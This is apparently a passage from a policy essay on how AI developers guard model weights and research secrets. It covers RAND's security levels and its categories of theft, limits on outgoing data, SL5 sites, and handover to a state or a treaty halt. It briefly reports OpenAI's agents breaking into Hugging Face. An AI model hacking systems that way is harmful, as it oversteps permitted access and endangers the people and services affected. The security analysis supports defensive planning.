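Researchers who leave alone or in small groups have an easier time because they don't try to take the project with them. David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 for his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left that August with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will invest in Dean's company and provide its cloud computing, so he will still depend on Google's data centres. These researchers can work differently at their new companies, but Google keeps the models they built before leaving.

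### The bunkers

*OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that Sutskever told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments around the world to want the technology badly, so he thought the scientists who created it would need protection. He added that it would be "optional whether you want to get into the bunker."

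The quotations come from people who were present, as reported in the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* and an extract from it in The Atlantic. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes a passage in which two more sources say that Sutskever often mentioned the bunker, so it was probably more than a single joke. But Hetzner and Ivanova mention no site, budget or builder, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024. He reportedly wanted the bunker because he feared governments that would want what his colleagues knew. The headline's phrase "doomsday bunker" suggests instead a shelter from the AI or from the end of civilisation, and one researcher who heard him speak did think that he expected AGI to bring about "a rapture".

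Hassabis has talked of developing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in a bunker. This goes further than Sutskever's remark because the research would take place inside, so the site would have to protect the work as well as the people. Neither idea has gone beyond talk. DeepMind's current head works in Mountain View, close to its owner.

A guarded site could protect people quite well from kidnapping. The scientists would no longer travel to work by predictable routes or sleep in houses that anyone could find, and a criminal gang would have to fight its way in. But Sutskever's version has two weaknesses. If the bunker is optional, a kidnapper can take someone who stayed at home and may know just as much. The bunker would also have to be ready well before AGI is released, because the scientists become worth kidnapping as soon as outsiders suspect they have succeeded.

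Walls are less effective against coercion. Someone who can't reach a researcher can threaten her parents, so the site would need room for relatives, and a team of a hundred might become a community of several hundred. A government can also use milder methods, such as freezing the company's bank accounts, cutting off the electricity or arresting people when they come out for medical treatment. Gathering everyone in one place may even help the government. If all five of a project's keyholders live in the bunker, whoever captures it will have the three needed to open the store of weights. Keeping three of them elsewhere would prevent this, but those three would lack the bunker's protection.

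A closed site could reduce leaks, since guards can search people for drives and keep phones outside, but people could still leak what they remember. The best-known precedent is Los Alamos, the isolated laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The army guarded it and censored the mail, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, still passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. AI companies have much less control over their employees than the army had at Los Alamos, and many of their researchers can get a job with a competitor within weeks. The press learned of Sutskever's bunker from his own colleagues.

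Los Alamos also depended on distant plants for its uranium, which came from Tennessee, and its plutonium, which came from Washington State. It could not have built a bomb without them. Scientists in an AI bunker would be in a similar position if their model ran in ordinary data centres. They would be safe, but someone could still copy the weights, cut the cable or take over the data centre. The scientists' knowledge would still be valuable, but an attacker with the weights could use the model without it.

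They could bring a copy inside. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 needs about eight processors, and a server that size draws about 10 to 15 kilowatts. A generator could power it on about 100 litres of diesel a day, so a well-stocked bunker could run one copy for months without an outside connection.

Training would require a much larger site. The 3,800 chips that Mistral used would fill 475 such servers and need roughly 5 to 7 megawatts before cooling, or at least a tanker lorry of diesel every day. In practice, the site would need its own grid connection, a steady supply of spare parts and dozens of technicians visiting regularly. Hassabis's version of the bunker would therefore be a guarded data centre with living quarters, and its occupants would still have to stop technicians from taking the weights.

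## Keeping few copies behind strong defences

The opposite of dispersal is to keep the weights in as few places as possible and defend those places well. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted his project's materials in several countries, but by November 2017 he favoured a closed project with guards in its server room. In 2024 RAND worked out the defences needed against attackers of different strengths. Other groups have since tried to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into something a company could build, but no leading developer appears to have reached it.

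### Six requirements for a good project

An AI researcher had asked Yudkowsky what qualities a good AGI project should have. His reply appeared four and a half years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He named six requirements:

- trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control of the system understand how hard and dangerous it is to make an AGI safe
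- closure: the project can keep its research inside a trusted group
- operational security: outsiders such as a foreign intelligence agency can't take the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year
- commitment to the common good, both for people alive now and in the long run
- an "alignment mindset": somebody with real technical authority can invent new ways to keep the system's aims in line with its makers' intentions, and everyone expects this to be terribly difficult
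- resources: the project has enough computing power, talent and private knowledge to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals

Yudkowsky graded each requirement as "token", "improving" or "adequate", and added grades above "adequate" for some requirements. A project with token closure lets people keep secrets, but somebody always objects that another laboratory will publish the same idea six months later. In an improving project, some staff understand why code, designs and lessons learned must stay private, and they form a closed group with the leaders' approval. Closure is adequate when everyone on the project agrees with it and receives only the information their work requires.

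At the token grade, the lowest level of operational security, strangers can't wander through the building. At the improving grade, the project encrypts its files and has staff sign confidentiality agreements, which is enough to stop "your little brother". At the adequate grade, even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code unnoticed. Everyone has passed screening like that used for secret government work, and the AGI runs in a room with vetted guards and no outside network connection, rather than on computers rented from Amazon.

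He was this strict because he expected the project to spend at least a year with a system that was already dangerous but that nobody could yet use safely, even for one limited task. During that year, anyone with a copy could strip out the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that if the key ideas leaked, a rival could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. On these assumptions, leaking a copy is far worse than losing the only one, which would destroy only the project's work. Someone who expects a stolen system to do only limited damage has less reason to accept his conclusion.

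In 2000 he wanted engineers to be able to carry the code away from bad directors. In 2017 he wanted directors who would not object if the technical leaders prepared to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. Both measures let the engineers act on their own judgement against the board's, but the first works best with many copies, while the second fails if a copy survives elsewhere, such as in Australia.

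No experiments support the list, and some of it would be hard for others to apply. Yudkowsky admitted that getting the alignment mindset right essentially meant, at the time, trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares. A commenter also pointed out that researchers can leave a well-guarded project and use what they learned at a competitor. When the list appeared in 2022, Rob Bensinger, another colleague, wrote that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements.

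### How RAND graded attackers and defences

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is much more useful to a security team than Yudkowsky's list, which is not detailed enough to buy equipment from. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The others came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

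The team then collected ways of stealing weights. It kept a method if somebody had already succeeded with it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in secret. The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

| Category | Methods | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | exploiting flaws in software |
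| Misusing credentials | 4 | stolen or guessed passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | flaws in the system that checks identity |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | a less secure copy elsewhere |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | imitating a model from its answers |
| Reaching closed data or networks | 3 | eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | hidden devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
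| Suppliers | 3 | compromised equipment or code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | bribery, extortion, planted staff |

The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic defences. Eight methods were probably infeasible for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

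RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions of the attackers. The layers in the last column are independent, so an attacker who defeats one still faces the others.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the attack | Budget | Layers |
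|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days | $1,000 | not specified |
| SL2 | professional opportunists | one person, several weeks | $10,000 | not specified |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months | $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | the most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 8 |

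An insider doesn't fit the figures for SL3, since one employee may have little money or skill but already has access. The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends partly on how much a state wants the model. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. A developer can therefore move into the top category by building a model its enemies want more, even if those enemies haven't changed.

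The lower levels are better supported than the higher ones, because experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operation. RAND's scores fall roughly in the middle of these opinions. They could be too optimistic, because several of the specialists said that the public never hears about most of the advanced attacks they know of.

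### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND (2024) named eight urgent priorities and thought companies could achieve most of them within about a year. Companies should write a security plan to prevent theft of the weights, gather all copies on a few monitored systems, and reduce the number of people with access. They should make it hard to copy the weights through the programs that use them, watch for insider threats, build several layers of defence, and hire outside teams to attack the system as a real opponent would. The eighth and hardest is to use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor.

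If a researcher's laptop holds a complete copy of a model's weights, a thief can steal them without getting past the data centre's guards and monitoring. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own machines and laptops, but expected this to become less common. The practice fails even RAND's SL2 standard, which allows weights only on servers.

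Centralising the copies doesn't prevent every kind of loss. A rival can train an imitation on the model's answers without obtaining the weights, so the developer has to limit or monitor its customers' queries to prevent this.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stealing the weights or giving in to someone who wanted them, the chance that at least one did so would be about 2% a year with 20 people and about 39% with 500. Nobody knows the true figure, and colleagues may influence one another, but the risk rises quickly with the number of people.

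A company can reduce the number of people who can read the weights while letting most of its researchers keep working with the model. RAND recommends a restricted interface that lets researchers run experiments on the model and receive the results, but not read out the weights. The engineers who maintain the interface remain a risk, so the SL3 measures include approval by more than one person for sensitive operations.

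At SL5, this approach conflicts with keeping backups. RAND includes a policy of irrecoverable keys, under which a lost key cannot be retrieved by other means. Any backup encrypted with that key would be useless, however many copies existed. RAND also puts security well ahead of availability at this level. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A developer that follows these rules accepts a higher chance of permanently losing its model in return for a lower chance of theft.

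### Why developers cap outgoing traffic

Slowing the outgoing connection from one gigabit to one megabit a second lengthens the theft of Mistral Large 4's 1.05-terabyte file from about 2.3 hours to about 97 days. A developer that expects to find any intruder within 30 days would need a cap below about 3.2 megabits a second. But RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and at one megabit a second a thief could copy the whole model more than three times in a year. The cap helps mainly by forcing the thief to send data steadily for months. The developer still has to notice this, for example by comparing the total data that leaves each week with what its staff can explain.

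The calculation also gives a reason to keep few copies. Suppose ten sites each hold the model and limit outbound traffic to one megabit per second. A thief who has broken into all ten can copy a different tenth of the file from each and have the whole file in less than ten days. Breaking into ten sites is harder than breaking into one, but if they all run the same software, one flaw may let the thief into all of them.

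Some experts told RAND that output limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others said they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different systems. A store of weights for research may need to send out very little data. But a public service that sends answers to a million people at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about four bytes a token, sends out 1.6 gigabits a second. At that speed, a thief could copy out the whole model in under an hour and a half. A single cap on the whole service would therefore have to be far too high to stop a thief, but the developer can set limits for each server and customer, and check that the outgoing data looks like ordinary answers.

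A low cap also constrains the developer. If a war or a flood threatens the site, the staff can't send a copy to safety in time, because the transfer would take 97 days. They would have to carry a drive out, which the guards are there to prevent, so the developer would need to decide in advance who may authorise it.

### Building for the strongest attackers

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that waits until its model is dangerous enough to need SL5 would therefore start too late.

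The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 50 people from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government, wants to shorten the delay. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to let American AI laboratories activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. The technology would be ready, but nobody would have to bear its full cost until a laboratory made that choice. A spy could still copy the weights before or during those months. The Task Force also thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

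Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of the Task Force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They claim only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop the top operations of the most capable attackers. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop included talks by Lisa Thiergart on the standard and by a RAND researcher on SL3. That month NIST also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and gaps in the security of AI data centres. A company can work from these documents, but it still has to build the site and have capable people try to break in.

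The most concrete design so far is in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026). An inference data centre runs trained models but doesn't train new ones. RAND now believes developers could build an SL5 site of this kind with proven technology. This only partly reverses its earlier view, because the design excludes much of what an AI company normally does.

The designers divide the system into separate parts, so that an intruder who gets into one doesn't automatically reach the others. They connect the parts with data diodes, devices that physically let data travel in only one direction. For example, a link that carries questions to the model can't also carry the weights away. The model still has to send its answers out, so the designers can't remove every exit, but they can concentrate their checks on the few that remain.

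They also use formal verification for the most critical components, which means proving mathematically that a component meets its specification for every possible input. Testing only shows that it behaved correctly in the cases tried. Such proofs are hard to produce for large programs, which is one reason RAND emphasizes minimal components with no unnecessary features. A proof also can't help if the specification is wrong or a guard lets the wrong person into the building.

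The site would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The site would be poorly suited to a popular chatbot that changes every few weeks.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that early versions of such sites could also serve as emergency refuges for models that turn out, after training, to need much better protection. A developer could arrange the transfer in advance as part of a contingency plan. But the weights would have spent months in an ordinary data centre during training, and moving them to a safer building doesn't recover a copy that someone has already taken.

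### Protecting what researchers know

A project that secures its model weights can still have its training methods stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A stolen method doesn't give a thief a working model immediately, as stolen weights do, but a thief with enough chips and good engineers can use it to improve every later model.

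RAND consulted 20 experts for this study, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 methods of attack, mostly carried over from the study of weights. The six new ones include coaxing secrets out of people in conversation, watching their screens and learning from former employees. The experts worried most about people. An employee can accidentally give away a valuable idea at a party, and a cap on outgoing traffic doesn't prevent such leaks, because a few sentences may be enough to convey the idea.

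Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments their central defence, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of closure. They define five levels, one for each of the same five classes of attacker. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third introduces formal compartments with code names, lists of authorised people and monitoring of what passes between them. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one can't read the contents of another. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments.

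The last rule is especially hard on AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different parts of a project. A specialist in data might never learn that a colleague's new training method makes half of her work unnecessary. An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secrets to another while answering an innocent question.

The restrictions also affect employees' private lives. The fourth level includes strict rules on international travel, checks on social media posts and a duty to report personal relationships. The fifth bans remote work on protected ideas and includes living quarters on the site. RAND considers this level necessary against the strongest states, and it is not far from Sutskever's bunker. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered the advanced physical measures essential, while some from ordinary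 cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

A developer can protect different assets at different levels. If it thinks spies mainly want the finished model, it could protect its weights at the fourth level and its research at the second. Yudkowsky would consider this reckless, because he thinks leaked ideas could lead to the same catastrophe.

### What the companies have in place

Anthropic gave one of the fuller public accounts of its security controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. Its safety framework requires these protections for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the model weights, a list of the only programs that staff computers may run, and preliminary limits on outgoing network traffic.

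Anthropic aimed these protections mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Shortly before activating them, it changed its policy so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

OpenAI has disclosed less detail. In October 2023 it said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun keeping some of its technology on offline computers, checking fingerprints at certain doors and blocking unapproved internet connections. It had also restricted who could discuss sensitive projects. RAND recommends similar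 measures, but the Financial Times did not establish how consistently OpenAI applied them.

Google DeepMind's published plans are a better guide to its security than any list of working controls. IFP criticised the company for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also criticised OpenAI for promising no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both criticisms concern what the companies had promised at the time, and companies often revise such promises. They may also do more than they promise, but outsiders cannot easily check.

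*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that Western AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. IAPS is particularly concerned because companies are building so quickly. Shielded rooms and separate networks are much cheaper to include in a design than to add once thousands of chips are running. The Institute for Security and Technology also says that the best current practice does not reach SL5.

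However, these organisations all campaign for better security, and the essay in IFP's collection comes from the same people as RAND's original study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately. An independent inspection of a company's defences would be far more convincing, provided enough of the results were made public.

### The price of strong security

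Cost alone would be a serious obstacle, since IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars. Alphabet's infrastructure budget could cover that, but a rival that spent the same money on ordinary chips would have more computing power. IFP argues that companies left to themselves will spend too little, because others would suffer most of the harm from a theft. This is a good argument for imposing the same requirement on every leading company, but it doesn't give any one company a reason to go first.

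Strong security also slows research, which makes it harder for a project to be both closed and at least a year ahead, as Yudkowsky wanted. Suppose security measures slow a project by 20% while an equally able rival works at full speed. The project then loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so a 12-month lead lasts five years. If security slows it by half, the lead lasts only two years. A single successful theft could remove most of the lead in a day, so the slower project may still be better off, but only if its security works and theft was otherwise likely.

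The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that strict measures were needed to protect the secrets and that these measures were expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense, which depends on what the next few models can do.

RAND wants outsiders to attack the defences, and at SL3 it would let an elite team see the design and the code. But strong defences can hinder outside researchers who study whether a model is safe. They may want to retrain it or examine its internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. They could visit the site or send experiments through the restricted interface that employees use, but the developer would decide who was allowed in and could watch what they were looking for. It might also make critics it dislikes wait a long time for access.

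Compartments can also hide problems from the company's own employees. Someone who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is dangerous, or may be unable to prove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from the second level upwards, but it helps only employees who know enough to report a problem.

A private developer may also lose its independence by adopting the best defences. Yudkowsky's grade above "adequate" for operational security meant military-quality protection. He doubted that anyone should seek it, because he thought it would be very difficult to trust the command of any organisation that could provide such force. RAND expects SL5 to need help from national security agencies, and IFP wants the government to own the full-scale sites, with private partners helping to run them. If a company kept its only copies at such a site, its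 own government would already hold the weights, even though they would be well protected from foreign spies.

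## Placing the system in the hands of a state or a joint project

Some people expect a state to take charge of any system powerful enough to decide a war. They therefore think a developer shouldn't try to keep its own government away from its model, and should arrange an orderly transfer while it can still negotiate the terms. Others would sell shares in the developer to the whole world, have rival governments inspect each other's data centres, or stop the work by treaty.

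### The case for a handover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "an insane proposition" that the American government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He meant this mainly as a forecast. He wrote that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy with AI.

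He gave several reasons why a company could not cope. If China made stealing the weights its top intelligence priority, a private company probably couldn't stop it without help from American intelligence agencies. A chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Companies in a race can't easily slow down to fix a safety problem, whereas a single project with a lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Only a state could defend the data centres from military attack or enforce limits on other countries' projects.

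The argument about theft has the most support, since RAND also expects SL5 to require help from national security agencies. But a company can accept that help and still decide what to train. The case for government control therefore depends more on who should command the system. Aschenbrenner argued that courts, laws and the habits of military officers have restrained the American state for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. OpenAI's board, for example, lost to its own staff within a week.

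*Situational Awareness* compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes this because armies also depend on electricity, steel and computing, and private companies supply most of these with the government as a customer. Which comparison is better depends on how much military advantage a short lead gives. A six-month lead in power stations doesn't let a country disarm its neighbours, but *Situational Awareness* suggests that a lead of months in superintelligence might decide a war. A government that agreed would be unlikely to settle for buying superintelligence from private companies.

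### What Washington has done so far

Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028.

Aschenbrenner's first prediction came true on time, at least for science tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model was already outperforming doctoral-level experts on advanced science questions. The mood in Washington has also changed roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. By October 2026, politicians from both parties were calling for action, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had listed autonomous hacking among the demonstrations that might frighten officials. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies in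 American laboratories might trigger a government project, but much of the recent alarm has come from the AI systems' own behaviour.

No such state project has appeared. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. An essay in Lawfare proposed the Apollo programme as a better model, because Apollo drew on much more of society. The Trump administration's new body is far more modest than either programme.

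President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. It will also review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and suggest stronger responses under existing powers.

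The Force will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The companies keep their models, and in late September several of them signed an accord to police themselves. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Aschenbrenner was right that the national security state would get involved, since the head of American intelligence now coordinates AI policy. Clayton's explanation that "The risk of not being first is high" resembles the argument in *Situational Awareness*. But a committee that writes a report is much less than the project to build superintelligence that Aschenbrenner forecast, which could still happen by the end of 2028.

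### What would change hands

A transfer need not look like nationalisation. Aschenbrenner suggested that the Department of Defense might deal with AI laboratories as it deals with Boeing, or that laboratories, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. The companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge their efforts. Researchers might keep the same employer while their work became a defence project.

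He expected the government to provide physical security for the data centres. Whoever commands the guards can control the weights, even if the company still legally owns them. The developer would also have to account for its other copies. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 fits on a portable drive, so officials could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy. A developer that secretly kept a backup would undermine the security that was supposed to justify the transfer.

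The developer can't reliably get the weights back after handing them over. If the government breaks its promises, a court might order it to return the building and pay damages, but officials could still have copies of the weights. The developer therefore needs to settle the terms before the transfer. DeepMind's founders found it hard to negotiate better terms after they had sold the company to Google.

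The most important term specifies who may order the system's use. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, orders would come through a government chain of command. A contractor could ask for limits on certain uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Google's agreement allows any lawful government purpose. Limits are also hard to enforce if the company can't see what the government does with the model on a classified network.

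The core team, which Aschenbrenner put at a few hundred researchers, would move to a secure location and face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, so the project would have to make exceptions or do without many of the foreign researchers in American laboratories. Others might refuse to join. More than 580 Google employees objected to a military contract, although it didn't require them to relocate.

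The Defense Production Act is the most important law for a transfer against the developer's will. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that it lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government could use its control over distribution to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. This would have much the same effect as nationalisation without the government formally taking over a company. But she warns that such a broad use of the law is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

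Secrecy laws would also make it riskier for staff to speak out. An employee who tells a journalist about a dangerous commercial model will probably lose her job, but she could go to prison if the model is classified.

### One project without rivals

The main objection to a single project is that it removes the checks that rivals provide. While several companies have comparable models, a researcher who distrusts one company can move to another, competitors have good reason to expose each other's mistakes, and a president who wants help with something illegal has to find a company willing to give it. After a merger, whoever commands the project has no rival with a comparable system, which is also a central concern of research on AI-enabled coups.

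Aschenbrenner answered that the government's nuclear weapons are restrained by courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by companies with nuclear weapons of their own. But a general's refusal matters because the government needs soldiers. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that AGI could automate much of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and war. A leader with AGI would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

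Secrecy can weaken the other restraints too. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died. A project as secret as Aschenbrenner's would be just as hard for Congress to supervise.

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether a single project would be a good idea. She assumes that the American government has already centralised AGI development under its direct control, and asks how to make this less dangerous. She announces four priorities but lists three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, remain able to abandon the race if it can't win safely, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with experts:

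- Information escalation: technical staff report to the leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- Pause protocols: work stops at agreed levels of risk, staff as well as leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage requires a safety case.
- Board oversight: Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model.
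- Audit and risk monitoring: internal auditors examine how the project manages its risks, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- Geopolitics division: specialists follow other countries' progress and write contingency plans for events such as stolen weights, military threats and an internal power grab.
- Verification project: engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI, possibly with controls built into the chips.
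- Automated research plan: the board limits how far AI may speed up AI research, and the project prepares safety work for its AI systems to do.

She suggests copying CRITIC for urgent reports. This system has carried warnings from American agencies to the president since 1959, and in its first year it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff who disagree with a decision to be able to argue their case anonymously through a representative and get a ruling.

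The board is the strongest of these safeguards, because a president could not lawfully abolish it without Congress. Unlike OpenAI's staff, its staff couldn't defeat the board by threatening to join Microsoft. But they would also have nowhere to go if the board were reckless or filled with the president's friends. All seven features operate inside one government. They seem well suited to preventing accidents and haste, but much less suited to stopping a leader who intends to misuse the system.

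### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom would leave AI development with private companies and spread their ownership as widely as possible. In his main example, a listed American company called AGI Corp sells shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including America's rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The US government could regulate the company and stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. But the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

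He hopes that powerful people in many countries would defend this promise because they would lose money if Washington broke it. The company would also place many of its data centres abroad, as far as security allowed. If Washington took over the company, other governments could seize the centres on their own territory. Like Yudkowsky's offshore copies, the foreign centres would put part of the project beyond its home government's reach, but they would also create more sites where thieves could try to steal the weights.

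Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they alone shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

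This comparison works better for money than for control. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and says the founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If one share in a thousand were of that kind and the rest carried one vote each, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would outvote everyone else. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread, but investors could still own nearly all of AGI Corp without being able to stop its founders.

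The model's main advantage is that the industry already roughly follows it, so nobody would have to invent a new institution in a hurry. Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several. A single AGI Corp would remove rival developers, just as a national project would. Several companies would keep one another in check, but he acknowledges that if one refused to build a harmful product, another might build it for profit.

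### Stopping, or slowing down together

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would probably count Bostrom's model as a version of what they call Light-Touch, in which companies lead and governments interfere little. They work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and say they have seen no credible account of how such a world stays stable. They rate the risks of four possible futures:

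| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | the American government races to control AI worldwide | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | companies continue much as they do now | high | high | medium | medium |
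| Threat of Sabotage | countries slow one another down by threatening attacks | medium | low | high | medium |

These ratings are judgements. Barnett and Scher agree with Aschenbrenner that a national project would help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they think the race would make war and loss of control more likely. They consider every scenario except the halt unacceptably dangerous.

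In the sabotage scenario, a data centre's defences must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening inside and interfere. A site at RAND's security level 3 (SL3) might meet both conditions, while a successful SL5 site could upset the balance by keeping those states out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty for a halt, and lists among the treaty's drawbacks the loss of America's lead and the risk that inspections could leak sensitive information. The treaty would also leave open what to do with models that already exist. Unless their owners destroyed them, somebody would have to guard the weights throughout the halt, which might last for decades.

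In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, known as Plan A, America and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes a group's scenario to which he contributed. Two governments would first find the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The article reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of the chips. Existing companies would still train the models, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would pause the limit at about the level of the most brilliant people and use systems at that level to work on making superintelligence safe. The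 group thinks a secret project with the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A developer would hand over much less under this plan than under Aschenbrenner's. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the group's supplements, leaves the companies as owners and operators of the research data centres, but American and Chinese auditors would monitor everything, and no human, inside or outside the company, could look directly at the weights. Nearly all the code and research would become public. Plan A would keep rival companies in several countries to stop anyone from gaining too much power, whereas a national project would remove those rivals.

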